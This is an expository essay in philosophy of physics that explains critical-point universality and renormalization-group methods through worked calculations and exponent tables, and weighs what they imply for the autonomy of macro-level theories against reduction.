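# Asymptotic explanation and the universality argument for the autonomy of macro-level theories

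## Universality near critical points, and the question it raises about levels of theory

Universality occurs when systems that differ in their small-scale make-up show the same large-scale behaviour. The standard example comes from phase transitions. Near certain temperatures, fluids made of quite different molecules change in the same way, down to the same numerical constants, and so do some magnets. In the 1970s physicists explained this with a technique called the renormalization group. Philosophers of science have since argued over what the explanation implies for the relation between theories of matter in bulk and theories of its particles. Robert Batterman holds that the explanation makes large-scale theories explanatorily independent of microscopic detail. John Norton, Jeremy Butterfield, Tarun Menon and Craig Callender reply that it is compatible with reduction, which means using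 a lower-level theory to explain the claims of a higher-level one.

### The liquid–gas critical point and the ferromagnet

When the right amount of water is heated in a strong, sealed vessel, the liquid at the bottom grows less dense and the vapour above it grows denser. At water's critical point, 647 K and about 22 megapascals, the two densities become equal and the surface between liquid and vapour disappears. Boiling at lower temperatures involves an abrupt jump in density. Menon and Callender's *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes* describes a route from liquid to gas that avoids this jump by heating the liquid past its critical temperature, lowering the pressure below the critical value, and then cooling it again.

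Iron also has a critical temperature, 1043 K. Below it, iron that has been in a magnetic field stays magnetized after the field is removed, because its atomic magnets line up with one another. The magnetization shrinks continuously as the iron warms and reaches zero at the critical temperature, above which the atomic magnets no longer stay aligned.

Physicists describe both cases with an order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of a transition and non-zero on the other. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, credits the idea to Lev Landau, who introduced it in 1937. For the fluid, the order parameter is the difference in density between liquid and vapour; for the magnet it is the net magnetization $M$. To compare substances with different critical temperatures $T_c$, one measures the distance from the critical point as a fraction, the reduced temperature $t$.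 Just below $T_c$ both order parameters follow a power law:

$$\rho_{\text{liquid}}-\rho_{\text{gas}} \propto t^{\beta}, \qquad M \propto t^{\beta}, \qquad t=\frac{T_c-T}{T_c}$$

The power $\beta$, called a critical exponent, determines how steeply the order parameter falls to zero. Moving a hundred times closer to the critical temperature shrinks the order parameter by a factor of 10 if $\beta$ is 1/2, but only by a factor of about 4.5 if $\beta$ is 0.326.

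Two more exponents, $\nu$ and $\alpha$, matter later. The correlation length, the typical distance over which fluctuations are correlated, grows as $|t|^{-\nu}$ near the critical point. In a near-critical fluid, one can picture it as the size of the largest droplets, which contain smaller bubbles of vapour, which in turn contain even smaller droplets. The specific heat, the energy needed to warm the substance by one degree, varies as $|t|^{-\alpha}$.

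### One curve for eight fluids

Physicists noticed the likeness between fluids and magnets long ago. Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers (1977), in *Critical-point universality and fluids*, recount that Pierre Curie, measuring nickel in 1895, noticed that its curves of magnetization against temperature closely resembled the density curves of carbon dioxide. In 1907 Pierre Weiss modelled a theory of nickel on Van der Waals's equation for fluids.

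E. A. Guggenheim made the likeness among fluids quantitative in 1945. He took the densities of coexisting liquid and vapour for eight fluids, divided each density by that fluid's critical density $\rho_c$ and each temperature by its critical temperature, and plotted the results together. All eight sets of points fall on one curve. The lecture note *Law of corresponding states* gives the empirical formula for the gap between its two branches:

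$$\frac{\rho_{\text{liquid}}-\rho_{\text{gas}}}{\rho_c}\approx\frac{7}{2}\left(1-\frac{T}{T_c}\right)^{1/3}$$

One per cent below the critical temperature, the right-hand side is about 0.75, so the two densities differ by about three quarters of the critical density.

Carbon dioxide and water have the same exponent but very different critical temperatures. Carbon dioxide reaches its critical point at 304 K, and water at more than twice that. These temperatures depend on how strongly the molecules attract one another, so predicting them requires molecular details.

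Guggenheim's plot shows more agreement than universality requires, because his fluids share the factor 7/2 as well as the exponent. Batterman, following the physicist Leo Kadanoff, states the weaker, modern claim. Across these systems, the functions that relate magnetization (or density), field and temperature have the same form, but each variable is multiplied by a factor that depends on the substance. A fluid and a magnet can therefore have the same $\beta$ but differ in every such factor.

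### The exponents, computed and measured

Van der Waals's theory and Weiss's are both mean-field theories, which replace the influence of a particle's neighbours with an average. Both give $\beta = 1/2$ for every substance, so mean-field theory already predicted a kind of universality, but with the wrong exponent. Menon and Callender put the observed value near 0.32 and attribute the failure to fluctuations, which an average leaves out. Mean-field theory itself implies that the correlation length diverges at the critical point, so the fluctuations it ignores matter most there.

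The Ising model, which includes the fluctuations, is a lattice of spins that each point up or down, with lower energy when neighbouring spins point the same way. On a two-dimensional lattice, $\beta$ is exactly 1/8. In three dimensions, the best values come from the conformal bootstrap, a method that uses consistency conditions on the correlations at a scale-invariant critical point to rule out candidate values. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) gives $\nu = 0.62997097$ and $\eta = 0.036297612$, with uncertainties only in the last two digits of each, where $\eta$ describes how correlations decay with distance at the critical point. The scaling relation $\beta = \nu(1+\eta)/2$ then gives $\beta \approx 0.3264$.

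Bounds of this kind fall short of being theorems because the computations test sampled points and round their arithmetic. Reehorst (2026), in *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap*, closed those gaps and proved that $\eta$ lies between 0.011 and 0.080 and $\nu$ between 0.565 and 0.690 for any theory that meets a stated list of assumptions. By the same scaling relation, $\beta$ must lie between about 0.286 and 0.372, a wide interval that still excludes the mean-field value. Reehorst adds that the belief that only one theory meets the assumptions is unproved and rests on renormalization-group universality itself.

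*Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists two measurements of $\beta$ for liquid–vapour transitions, 0.324 ± 0.002 and 0.341 ± 0.002. The first agrees with the Ising value, but the second is about 4 per cent too high, and the two differ by far more than their quoted errors. Gravity is one reason to be cautious about such figures. Lipa, Nissen and colleagues, in *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity*, note that in a sample of xenon one millimetre high, the fluid's own weight produces density differences that distort the results once $t$ falls below about $10^{-4}$. Farther from the critical point, correction terms shift the apparent exponent. The direct evidence that fluids share the Ising value of $\beta$ is therefore good to a few per cent, and the more precise values come from calculations on the model.

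Physicists call a set of systems with the same exponents a universality class. The Ising class includes the liquid–vapour transitions of simple fluids, transitions in fluid mixtures, and those of uniaxial antiferromagnets, whose spins favour a single axis (Pelissetto and Vicari 2002, *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*). A system's class depends on its dimension and on the number of components $n$ of the spin (Franklin 2018, *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*). Fluids and uniaxial magnets have $n = 1$. A magnet whose spins can turn freely in space has $n = 3$ and different exponents, so fluids share their exponents with only some magnets.

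Older tables of critical exponents are misleading about superfluid helium. Near 2.2 K, liquid helium-4 passes through the lambda transition, below which part of it flows without friction. Batterman's table, based on data Kadanoff published in 1971, lists $\beta$ as 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon, 0.359 for superfluid helium and 0.315 for the three-dimensional Ising ferromagnet. Batterman puts them all in one class because the values agree within experimental error. But physicists now put the lambda transition in the XY class, also called O(2), because its order parameter is a quantum wavefunction with a magnitude and a phase, so $n = 2$. Hasenbusch (2025), in *Eliminating leading and subleading corrections to scaling*, used simulation to compute $\nu = 0.671718$ and $\eta = 0.03816$ for this class, which give $\beta \approx 0.3487$.

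| System | $\beta$ | $\nu$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field theory | 1/2 | 1/2 | exact within the theory |
| Ising model, two dimensions | 1/8 | 1 | exact |
| Ising model, three dimensions | 0.3264 | 0.62997 | computed from Chang and colleagues |
| Liquid–vapour transitions | 0.324 ± 0.002; 0.341 ± 0.002 | – | measurements listed in *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* |
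| XY model, three dimensions | 0.3487 | 0.67172 | computed from Hasenbusch |
| Helium, lambda transition | – | 0.6717 ± 0.0004 (1984); 0.6709 ± 0.0001 (space flight) | measurements listed in Hasenbusch |

The gap in $\beta$ between the Ising and XY classes is only 7 per cent, which the measurements of 1971 could easily miss. The classes differ more clearly in the specific heat exponent, which in three dimensions is $\alpha = 2 - 3\nu$, or about +0.110 for the Ising class and −0.015 for the XY class. Because of this difference in sign, the specific heat grows without bound at the transition in the Ising class but rises to a finite peak in the XY class.

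The correction removes one of Batterman's examples but otherwise does little to weaken his argument. It supports the rule, which he quotes from Kadanoff, that a system's universality class depends on its dimension and the symmetry of its order parameter. Helium-4 also has an ordinary liquid–vapour critical point, near 5.2 K, where it belongs to the same class as other fluids, so the same atoms fall into two classes depending on the transition they undergo.

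The measured and theoretical values of $\alpha$ for helium's lambda transition differ. Gravity disturbs this transition much less than an ordinary critical point, and in 1992 Lipa's team flew a helium sample on the Space Shuttle to reduce the effect further. They measured the specific heat to within two billionths of a kelvin of the transition and found $\alpha = -0.0127 \pm 0.0003$. Hasenbusch's $\nu$ implies $\alpha = -0.0152$, about eight experimental error bars away. Chester, Landry and colleagues (2019), in *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents*, had already reached the same value with the bootstrap, a method independent of simulation. Rychkov and Su (2023), in *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap*, regard the controversy as resolved in favour of the simulations.

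The experimental number looks like the weaker one. A 1984 measurement, based on the speed of temperature waves in the superfluid, agrees with theory. Lipa's team first extracted −0.0105 ± 0.0004 from the same flight and later revised it by more than five times that error bar, so choices in the analysis can evidently shift the result by more than the quoted uncertainty. Hasenbusch asks for a reanalysis or a new experiment. If the gap remained afterwards, it would contradict the theory's prediction that helium and the XY model have exactly the same exponents.

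### Why textbooks take the thermodynamic limit

Thermodynamics represents a phase transition as a singularity in the free energy, a point at which the function is not infinitely differentiable. Statistical mechanics, which derives bulk properties from the possible states of the particles, obtains the free energy $F$ from the partition function $Z$:

$$F=-kT\ln Z, \qquad Z=\sum_n e^{-E_n/kT}$$

Here $E_n$ is the energy of state $n$ and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. A lattice of $N$ up-or-down spins has $2^N$ states, so the sum has finitely many terms. At any temperature above zero, each term is a positive, analytic (roughly, smooth) function of $T$. Their sum is also positive and analytic, so its logarithm is analytic. The free energy of a finite lattice therefore has no singularity above zero temperature, and the lattice has no phase transition there by the thermodynamic definition.

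A crude model of a cold magnet makes it clear how an infinite system escapes. Suppose that only two states of the $N$ spins matter, all up and all down, and that in a magnetic field $h$ they have energies $-Nmh$ and $+Nmh$, where $m$ is the strength of one spin. Then

$$\frac{F}{N}=-\frac{kT}{N}\ln\left[2\cosh\frac{Nmh}{kT}\right]\;\longrightarrow\;-m|h| \quad\text{as } N\to\infty$$

The left-hand function is smooth for every finite $N$, but its limit has a corner at $h=0$, where the magnetization jumps from one direction to the other. With $10^{23}$ spins, roughly the number in a small piece of metal, the smooth curve differs noticeably from the limit only where $h$ is around $10^{-23}\,kT/m$, which is too small for any instrument to resolve.

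T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang found the general pattern in 1952 by looking for where $Z$ is zero, since its logarithm is singular there. In a finite Ising model, $Z$ is never zero for a real field, but it is zero for certain complex ones. In the toy model, the nearest of these zeros lies a distance $\pi kT/2Nm$ from the real axis. The zeros approach the axis as $N$ grows, and they reach it only when $N$ is infinite.

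Textbooks therefore take the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of particles and the volume go to infinity while the density stays fixed. Lars Onsager took this limit in 1944 when he became the first to derive a phase transition from the partition function of the two-dimensional Ising model. The correlation length can also diverge only in this limit, because it cannot exceed the size of a finite sample, but real samples contain a finite number of molecules.

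### Reduction, multiple realizability and Fodor's puzzle

The classic philosophical account of reduction is Ernest Nagel's, in *The Structure of Science* (1961). According to Nagel, one theory reduces to another when its laws can be deduced from the other's laws, together with bridge principles for terms that the lower-level theory lacks. The usual example of a bridge principle is the link between the temperature of a gas and the average kinetic energy of its molecules.

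Critical phenomena raise two difficulties for this picture. The singularities of thermodynamics do not follow from the statistical mechanics of any finite system, so the deduction seems to need an infinite system that does not exist. Universality is a separate difficulty, and an answer to one need not answer the other. If each fluid had its own value of $\beta$, the singularities would remain but there would be no universality to explain. And large fluids and magnets would still resemble one another even if every singularity were replaced with a very steep but smooth change.

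The difficulty about universality is closely related to multiple realizability in the philosophy of mind and of the special sciences, which is the idea that a single higher-level property can have many different lower-level bases. A standard example is money, which can take the form of coins, banknotes or entries in a bank's ledger, though these have no interesting physical property in common. Jerry Fodor argued from such cases that the laws of economics or psychology will not correspond to laws of physics. Reutlinger, in *Why Is There Universal Macro-Behavior?*, treats universality and multiple realizability as the same phenomenon, at least for the purposes of this debate. Critical exponents have one advantage over money as an example because they are numbers, so one can say how closely two realizers agree.

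Fodor also saw that multiple realizability raises a question it does not answer. In a 1997 passage that Reutlinger quotes, he asks "why there should be (how there could be) macro level regularities at all", given how complicated and varied the underlying processes are. He found it a complete mystery that the micro-level "somehow" settles into stable large-scale patterns.

Separate explanations of why each system behaves as it does can easily be mistaken for an answer to Fodor's question of why different systems behave alike. Franklin imagines a traveller who finds that in every house she visits the youngest child sleeps with head lower than feet. One family says that this will make the child taller, another that it improves the intelligence, and a third that it keeps the head cool. Each answer might be a good account of what that family does, but the traveller would still want to know why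 they all do it. Similarly, someone might derive $\beta \approx 0.326$ from the forces between water molecules, and then separately from those between carbon dioxide molecules. Unless the two derivations shared some step, their agreement would look like a coincidence.

Batterman proposes that physicists have already solved Fodor's mystery for critical phenomena. The renormalization group traces the agreement among different systems to a common fixed point, a description that further coarse-graining and rescaling leave unchanged. Batterman bases the case for the autonomy of large-scale theories on how this explanation works.

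## How the renormalization group explains universality

The renormalization group (RG) is a method for redescribing a system at larger and larger scales. Leo Kadanoff proposed in 1966 that one could treat blocks of neighbouring spins as if they were single spins, and in the 1970s Kenneth Wilson turned the idea into a way of calculating critical exponents. Wu (2021), in *Explaining Universality*, divides each round of the method into three steps:

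1. *Coarse-grain.* Group the components into blocks $b$ times as wide as the original spacing and give each block a single variable. Then sum over all the small-scale arrangements that are compatible with the block variables.
2. *Rescale.* Divide all lengths by $b$, so that neighbouring blocks are as far apart as neighbouring components were before.
3. *Renormalize.* Find the interaction strengths between blocks that keep the partition function, and so the bulk properties, the same.

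The result is a system of the same general kind, so one can apply another round and follow how the interaction strengths change. The physical system itself does not change. Delamotte (2008) stresses in *An introduction to the nonperturbative renormalization group* that a round of the RG corresponds to nothing an experimenter could do to a magnet.

Universality follows if many different starting points lead to the same place. The central limit theorem of probability is the simplest example.

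### The central limit theorem

We start with independent random numbers from one distribution, such as the waiting times between clicks of a Geiger counter, and subtract the mean from each. We then add them up in blocks of $b$ and divide each total by $\sqrt{b}$, which keeps the spread from growing with block size. If the original variance is finite, the distribution of the rescaled totals approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as the blocks grow.

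Cumulants make it easy to see why. These are numbers $\kappa_n$ that describe the shape of a distribution: $\kappa_1$ is the mean, $\kappa_2$ the variance, $\kappa_3$ measures lopsidedness and $\kappa_4$ the weight of the tails. They come from the expansion

$$\ln\langle e^{uX}\rangle=\sum_{n\ge 1}\kappa_n\frac{u^n}{n!}$$

For independent variables the average on the left becomes a product, so the logarithms add, and the $n$th cumulant of a sum of $b$ variables is $b\kappa_n$. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt b$ then divides its $n$th cumulant by $b^{n/2}$. Together,

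$$\kappa_n'=b^{\,1-n/2}\,\kappa_n$$

With blocks of 100, the variance stays the same, the third cumulant shrinks by a factor of 10 and the fourth by a factor of 100. Waiting times follow the exponential distribution, which has a skewness (the third cumulant in units of the standard deviation cubed) of 2. In blocks of 100, the skewness falls to 0.2, and the fourth cumulant, in units of the standard deviation to the fourth power, falls from 6 to 0.06. For tosses of a fair coin, the skewness is already 0, and the fourth-order number goes from −2 to −0.02. Although waiting times and coin tosses have little in common, their block sums become more alike as the blocks grow because every cumulant that distinguishes them, apart from the variance, shrinks toward zero.

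A Gaussian with mean zero is a fixed point of this procedure, since the sum of two independent copies, divided by $\sqrt2$, has the same distribution as each copy. Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, considers small deformations of the Gaussian and finds that one round with $b=2$ multiplies them by $2^{1-k/2}$ for $k=0,1,2,\dots$, in agreement with the formula for the cumulants. In RG terms, the mean is relevant because it grows by $\sqrt b$ per round unless one subtracts it. The cumulants from the third upwards are irrelevant because they shrink. The variance stays the same, so it is marginal, and each value of the variance gives a separate Gaussian fixed point.

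A different rescaling can lead to different fixed points. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite, and the sum of $b$ Cauchy variables has the original distribution only if one divides it by $b$ instead of $\sqrt b$. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues vary the rescaling in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (2010) and obtain the whole family of such distributions, the Lévy stable laws, as fixed points.

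The theorem also assumes independence, and spins near a critical point are strongly correlated. Jona-Lasinio studies Freeman Dyson's hierarchical model, in which spins combine into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on, with an energy at every level that favours agreement between the two halves. A number $c$ between 1 and 2 sets how strongly the large blocks interact. At high temperature, the sum of $N$ spins divided by $\sqrt N$ still becomes Gaussian. At the critical temperature, the variance of that quantity diverges, and the sum has to be divided by a higher power of $N$ to get a finite limit, about $N^{0.71}$ when $c=1.5$. The limit is again Gaussian if $c$ is above $\sqrt 2$. Just below $\sqrt 2$, the Gaussian becomes unstable, and the rescaled sums approach a new distribution with a fourth-power term in its exponent. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) accordingly describes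 the RG as a generalization of the central limit theorem.

### Summing out spins in a chain

For a magnet, the object that changes from round to round is the Hamiltonian, the function that assigns an energy to every arrangement of the spins. If one writes the Ising model's up and down spins as $s_i=+1$ and $s_i=-1$, an arrangement has a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(K\sum_{\langle ij\rangle}s_is_j\Big),\qquad K=\frac{J}{kT}$$

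where the sum runs over pairs of neighbours and $J$ is the strength of the interaction. A large coupling $K$ means a low temperature.

In a one-dimensional chain one can carry out the procedure exactly, by summing over every second spin. If the two neighbours of a spin agree, its two possible values contribute $e^{2K}+e^{-2K}=2\cosh 2K$. If they disagree, they contribute 2. A direct coupling $K'$ between the neighbours would favour agreement by a factor of $e^{2K'}$, so

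$$e^{2K'}=\cosh 2K,\qquad K'=\tfrac12\ln\cosh 2K$$

In a chain that starts at $K=1$, the coupling falls to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. Since $\cosh 2K$ is less than $e^{2K}$ for any positive $K$, the coupling shrinks in every round, and any chain above zero temperature approaches $K=0$, where the spins are independent. The one-dimensional Ising model therefore has no critical point above zero temperature.

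The same trick is harder to apply on a square lattice. Each spin has four neighbours, and summing over it couples every pair of them, including those diagonally across the gap, and adds a term that involves all four at once. The next round generates still more kinds of interaction, so some approximation becomes necessary.

### The triangular lattice to first order

Th. Niemeijer and J. M. J. van Leeuwen carried out the first block-spin calculation, according to the review *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics* (2013). They used a triangular lattice, on which each spin has six neighbours, and grouped the spins into triangles so that every spin belongs to exactly one. The triangles form a new triangular lattice whose spacing is $\sqrt3$ times the old one. Each triangle gets a block spin that points the same way as most of its three spins. The derivation below comes from MIT's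 lecture notes *The Niemeijer–van Leeuwen Cumulant Approximation*.

Ignore the bonds between triangles at first. Four arrangements make a block spin point up. With all three spins up, the three bonds inside the triangle contribute a weight of $e^{3K}$. With one spin down, one bond is satisfied and two are not, for a weight of $e^{-K}$, and there are three such arrangements. Any particular spin is up in the first arrangement and in two of the other three, so its average value in an up block is

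$$\varphi(K)=\frac{e^{3K}+e^{-K}}{e^{3K}+3e^{-K}}$$

In a down block the average is $-\varphi$.

Now put back the bonds between triangles. Two bonds join each pair of neighbouring triangles. To first order in these bonds, one can replace the product of the two spins at the ends of a bond with the product of their averages, which is $\varphi^2$ times the product of the block spins. The coupling between neighbouring blocks is therefore

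$$K'=2K\,\varphi(K)^2$$

For small $K$, $\varphi$ is close to 1/2 and the coupling halves in each round. For large $K$, $\varphi$ is close to 1 and the coupling doubles. In between there is one value that stays the same, where $\varphi^2=1/2$:

$$K^*=\frac14\ln\frac{3-\sqrt2}{\sqrt2-1}\approx 0.336$$

If a magnet starts slightly too hot, at $K=0.30$, its coupling falls with each step to 0.280, 0.252, 0.214 and 0.168, towards complete disorder at $K=0$. If it starts slightly too cold, at $K=0.37$, the coupling rises to 0.394, 0.437, 0.519 and 0.695, towards complete order. The fixed point between these two starting values marks the critical temperature. This approximation puts that temperature too low, because its critical coupling is higher than the exact value of 0.275.

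The exponent comes from how fast the flow leaves the fixed point. Differentiating the recursion at $K^*$ gives

$$\frac{dK'}{dK}\bigg|_{K^*}\approx 1.62$$

so each round multiplies a small distance from the critical point by 1.62. The same round divides the correlation length, counted in lattice spacings, by $\sqrt3$. If the correlation length varies as the distance to the power $-\nu$, these facts are consistent only if $1.62^{\nu}=\sqrt3$, and hence

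$$\nu=\frac{\ln\sqrt3}{\ln 1.62}\approx 1.13$$

The exact value is 1. A magnetic field $h$ that acts on every spin gives a second exponent, $y_h$. The field grows by a factor of $3\varphi=2.12$ per round, because three spins contribute to each block. This factor equals $(\sqrt3)^{y_h}$, so $y_h\approx1.37$. In two dimensions, $\beta=\nu(2-y_h)$.

| Triangular-lattice Ising model | First-order calculation | Exact |
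|---|---|---|
| Critical coupling | 0.336 | 0.275 |
| $\nu$ | 1.13 | 1 |
| $y_h$ | 1.37 | 1.875 |
| $\beta$ | 0.72 | 0.125 |

Textbooks usually quote the result for $\nu$, which is off by 13 per cent. The same calculation gives a value for $\beta$ that is wrong by a factor of nearly six, which is less accurate than mean-field theory.

The errors come from treating the bonds between triangles as a small correction. Those bonds are as strong as the bonds inside the triangles and twice as numerous, so the first-order term may not be enough. An exact calculation would also generate infinitely many new interactions, which the first-order result leaves out. At second order, Niemeijer and van Leeuwen found two additional couplings between more distant spins and a new estimate of $\nu$, about 0.95. According to MIT's notes, that estimate is probably close to the exact value by accident.

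In an exact calculation, one huge block would give the same answer as many small blocks in succession. Delamotte explains that physicists use small blocks because a rough approximation is tolerable over each small step. For example, suppose we approximate exponential decay over a short time $\tau$ by the factor $1-\tau$. Applying this factor once to a whole unit of time gives 0, while applying it ten times to tenths of a unit gives 0.349, which is much closer to the exact value of 0.368.

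### The flow and its fixed points

The first-order calculation has a single coupling, $K$. It gives a critical point but cannot show universality, because the magnets it describes can differ only in their value of $K$. The second-order calculation also allows interactions between second and third neighbours, so it can show universality. Niemeijer and van Leeuwen's fixed point in this three-parameter space has only one unstable direction.

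In general, one allows every interaction that is compatible with the symmetry of the system, with strengths $K_1,K_2,K_3$ and so on without end. Each Hamiltonian is then a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions. One round of the RG moves every point to another, and repeated rounds make up the RG flow. A fixed point $K^*$ is a Hamiltonian that a round leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, small displacements obey a linear rule:

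$$\delta K_i'=\sum_j M_{ij}\,\delta K_j,\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{\partial K_i'}{\partial K_j}\bigg|_{K^*}$$

The eigenvectors of the matrix $M$ are combinations of couplings that a round multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, which we can write as $b^{y_i}$. Such a combination is a relevant parameter if $\lambda_i$ is greater than 1 ($y_i>0$), irrelevant if it is less than 1 ($y_i<0$), and marginal if it equals 1. The linear rule does not determine whether marginal parameters slowly grow or shrink.

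Each round divides the correlation length by $b$, so a Hamiltonian can stay fixed only if its correlation length is zero or infinite. The correlation length is zero in the completely ordered and completely disordered states. At a critical point it is infinite and stays infinite when divided by $b$, so a critical Hamiltonian remains critical after every round. Menon and Callender suggest imagining a critical Ising lattice seen through squinted eyes, so that the smallest clusters blur but clusters of all sizes remain. Delamotte cautions against taking such pictures literally. In the three-dimensional model, ordinary clusters of the minority spin already join up across the sample at a temperature below the critical one, where the free energy has no singularity.

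The Hamiltonians with infinite correlation length form the critical surface. Heating a substance moves its Hamiltonian along a line, which crosses the surface at the critical temperature. The lines for water and carbon dioxide cross the surface at different points. If the flow leads from both points to the same fixed point, they lie in that fixed point's basin of attraction, and the two fluids belong to the same universality class.

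No experiment is exactly at the critical temperature, so the explanation also has to cover systems nearby. Let $t$ be the relevant parameter that measures the distance from the critical temperature, with exponent $y_1>0$, and let $v$ stand for an irrelevant one, with $y_2<0$. Coarse-graining by a total factor $s$ gives

$$\xi(t,v)=s\,\xi\big(s^{y_1}t,\;s^{y_2}v\big)$$

One is free to choose $s$. Taking $s=t^{-1/y_1}$, so that the first argument becomes 1, gives

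$$\xi(t,v)=t^{-1/y_1}\,\xi\big(1,\;t^{|y_2|/y_1}v\big)$$

As $t$ goes to zero, the second argument also goes to zero. The correlation length then grows as $t^{-1/y_1}$ whatever the value of $v$, so the exponent $\nu=1/y_1$ depends only on the fixed point. Similar steps with a magnetic field added give the other exponents. Magnets have two relevant parameters, temperature and field, so only two of the exponents are independent, and one can calculate $\beta$ from $\nu$ and $\eta$.

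The derivation also explains how members of a class differ. A substance's critical temperature depends on where its line crosses the critical surface, which depends on all the couplings, including the irrelevant ones. The RG parameter $t$ is proportional to the measured reduced temperature, but the constant of proportionality varies between substances, which produces the substance-specific factors in Kadanoff's version of universality. The term in $v$ produces the corrections that appear farther from the critical point. "Irrelevant" therefore means irrelevant to the limiting behaviour near a particular fixed point. A parameter that is irrelevant at one fixed point can be relevant at another, as the fourth-power term in Dyson's model is on one side of $c=\sqrt2$.

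### Momentum-space methods

Block spins are an example of a real-space method, in which one groups components by their position. Most precise RG calculations group fluctuations by wavelength instead. One replaces the lattice of spins with a smooth field $\phi(x)$, roughly the local magnetization, and breaks its variation up into waves. A round of the RG sums over the shortest waves, those with wavenumbers between $\Lambda/s$ and the maximum $\Lambda$, and then rescales. The usual Hamiltonian, with the factor $1/kT$ absorbed, is

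$$H=\int d^dx\,\Big[\tfrac12(\nabla\phi)^2+\tfrac12 r\phi^2+\tfrac{1}{4!}u\phi^4\Big]$$

where $d$ is the dimension of space. Without the $u$ term the theory is Gaussian and one can solve it exactly. Rescaling lengths by $s$ keeps the first term fixed only if $\phi$ is multiplied by $s^{(d-2)/2}$, and near the Gaussian fixed point the coefficient of $\phi^n$ then changes by a factor of

$$s^{\,d-n(d-2)/2}$$

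This rule plays the same role as the rule for cumulants. For $\phi^2$ the exponent is always 2, so the temperature-like parameter $r$ is relevant. For $\phi^4$, whose coefficient is $u$, the exponent is $4-d$. Above four dimensions $u$ shrinks to zero, and the mean-field exponents are correct. Below four dimensions $u$ grows, and the flow goes to a different fixed point.

Just below four dimensions the new fixed point is close to the Gaussian one, so one can expand in powers of the small parameter $\epsilon=4-d$. Wilson and Kogut develop this method in *The renormalization group and the ε expansion*. To first order, $\nu=\tfrac12+\tfrac{\epsilon}{12}$ and $\beta=\tfrac12-\tfrac{\epsilon}{6}$. Setting $\epsilon=1$ for three dimensions gives 0.583 and 0.333, compared with 0.630 and 0.326 from the conformal bootstrap. The expansion's advantage over the triangular-lattice calculation is that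 it has a definite small parameter, although $\epsilon=1$ is not small. Delamotte points out that the coefficients of such series grow factorially, so adding terms eventually makes the answer worse unless one resums the series with special techniques.

A real-space calculation starts from a particular lattice and so gives an estimate of its critical temperature, whereas the field theory has already discarded the lattice. *Seven- and eight-loop critical exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model* (2026) obtains Ising exponents from the $\phi^4$ theory by assuming that the two models belong to the same universality class. Such a calculation therefore counts as evidence for universality only when one compares its result with exponents obtained directly from the lattice, for instance by simulation.

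The fixed point's coordinates depend on how one defines the blocks, so they differ between RG methods. Jona-Lasinio notes that the exponents nevertheless agree when a differentiable change of variables connects the methods. Approximations can spoil this agreement, as the estimates from the triangular lattice show.

Physicists use momentum-space methods in particle physics too. Butterfield and Bouatta (2014), in *Renormalization for Philosophers*, explain how the flow accounts for the success of relatively simple quantum field theories. More complicated interactions may exist at very high energies, but their effects dwindle at the energies accelerators can reach. Butterfield and Bouatta emphasize that this result concerns a whole space of theories, whereas philosophers have tended to think that explanations target single events or laws.

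### Why dimension and symmetry still matter

Coarse-graining removes many differences between systems, but it preserves their dimension and symmetry. Blocks of a two-dimensional lattice form another two-dimensional lattice. Flipping every spin flips every block majority, so if the original Hamiltonian is symmetric between up and down, the Hamiltonian for the blocks is too. Systems that differ in dimension or symmetry start in different spaces of Hamiltonians, and a symmetry-preserving flow keeps them in those spaces.

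A crude real-space scheme due to A. A. Migdal and Kadanoff shows the effect of dimension. On a square lattice, they shift half the bonds sideways so that the remaining bonds are twice as strong, and then sum over spins as in a chain. The chain's formula becomes $K'=\tfrac12\ln\cosh 4K$. With the doubled bonds, the coupling no longer shrinks from every starting value, and a critical fixed point appears at $K^*=0.305$ (the exact critical coupling is 0.441). In three dimensions the bonds are four times as strong, and the scheme gives a critical coupling of 0.065 (the true value is 0.222) and $\nu\approx1.07$ (the true value is 0.63). The scheme correctly predicts a transition in two and three dimensions and none in one, but its numbers get less accurate as the dimension rises.

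The symmetry argument fits fluids less neatly than magnets, because no exact symmetry connects liquid with vapour. A fluid can belong to the Ising class only if this asymmetry affects only parameters that an experimenter can adjust or that die away. The number of relevant parameters is consistent with this, since one reaches a fluid's critical point by adjusting two quantities, temperature and pressure, and a magnet's by adjusting temperature and field. To derive bounds, Reehorst assumes, among other things, that exactly one relevant parameter changes sign when the spins flip and at most one does not. Reehorst also proves that one of the second kind must exist.

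Wu distinguishes why members of a class behave alike from why dimension and symmetry determine the class, and considers the RG's answer to the second question less clear. That seems right, because the preservation argument shows that dimension and symmetry can make a difference at large scales but not whether other features can too. Some can, since Dyson's hierarchical model has different exponents for different values of $c$ even though its symmetry stays the same. The rule that only dimension and symmetry matter applies to systems with short-range forces, and physicists support it by calculating eigenvalues at particular fixed points and by comparing exponents.

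### What is proved and what is assumed

The whole account depends on the assumption that the flow from every point in some region of the critical surface converges to the same fixed point. Delamotte labels this assumption "Hypothesis" and adds that one must check it for each system. The derivation of the exponents also assumes that the flow is smooth near the fixed point and that the eigenvalues are real.

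Mathematicians have proved the corresponding statements for the central limit theorem and, with more effort, for some hierarchical models. For the two-dimensional Ising model, Dmitry Chelkak and Stanislav Smirnov proved that the critical point is conformally invariant in the continuum limit, meaning that its large-scale statistics are unchanged by any transformation that preserves angles. Arz (2026) observes in *Cluster Representation of Renormalization Group Transformations* that their proof uses exact identities special to the Ising model, so it confirms a prediction of the RG without establishing universality. For the three-dimensional model, *Critical Ising Model on the Periodic Cubic Lattice $(\mathbb{Z}/L\mathbb{Z})^{3}$* (2026) lists the rigorous construction of the large-scale limit as an open problem, and Reehorst describes conformal invariance as a well-supported conjecture.

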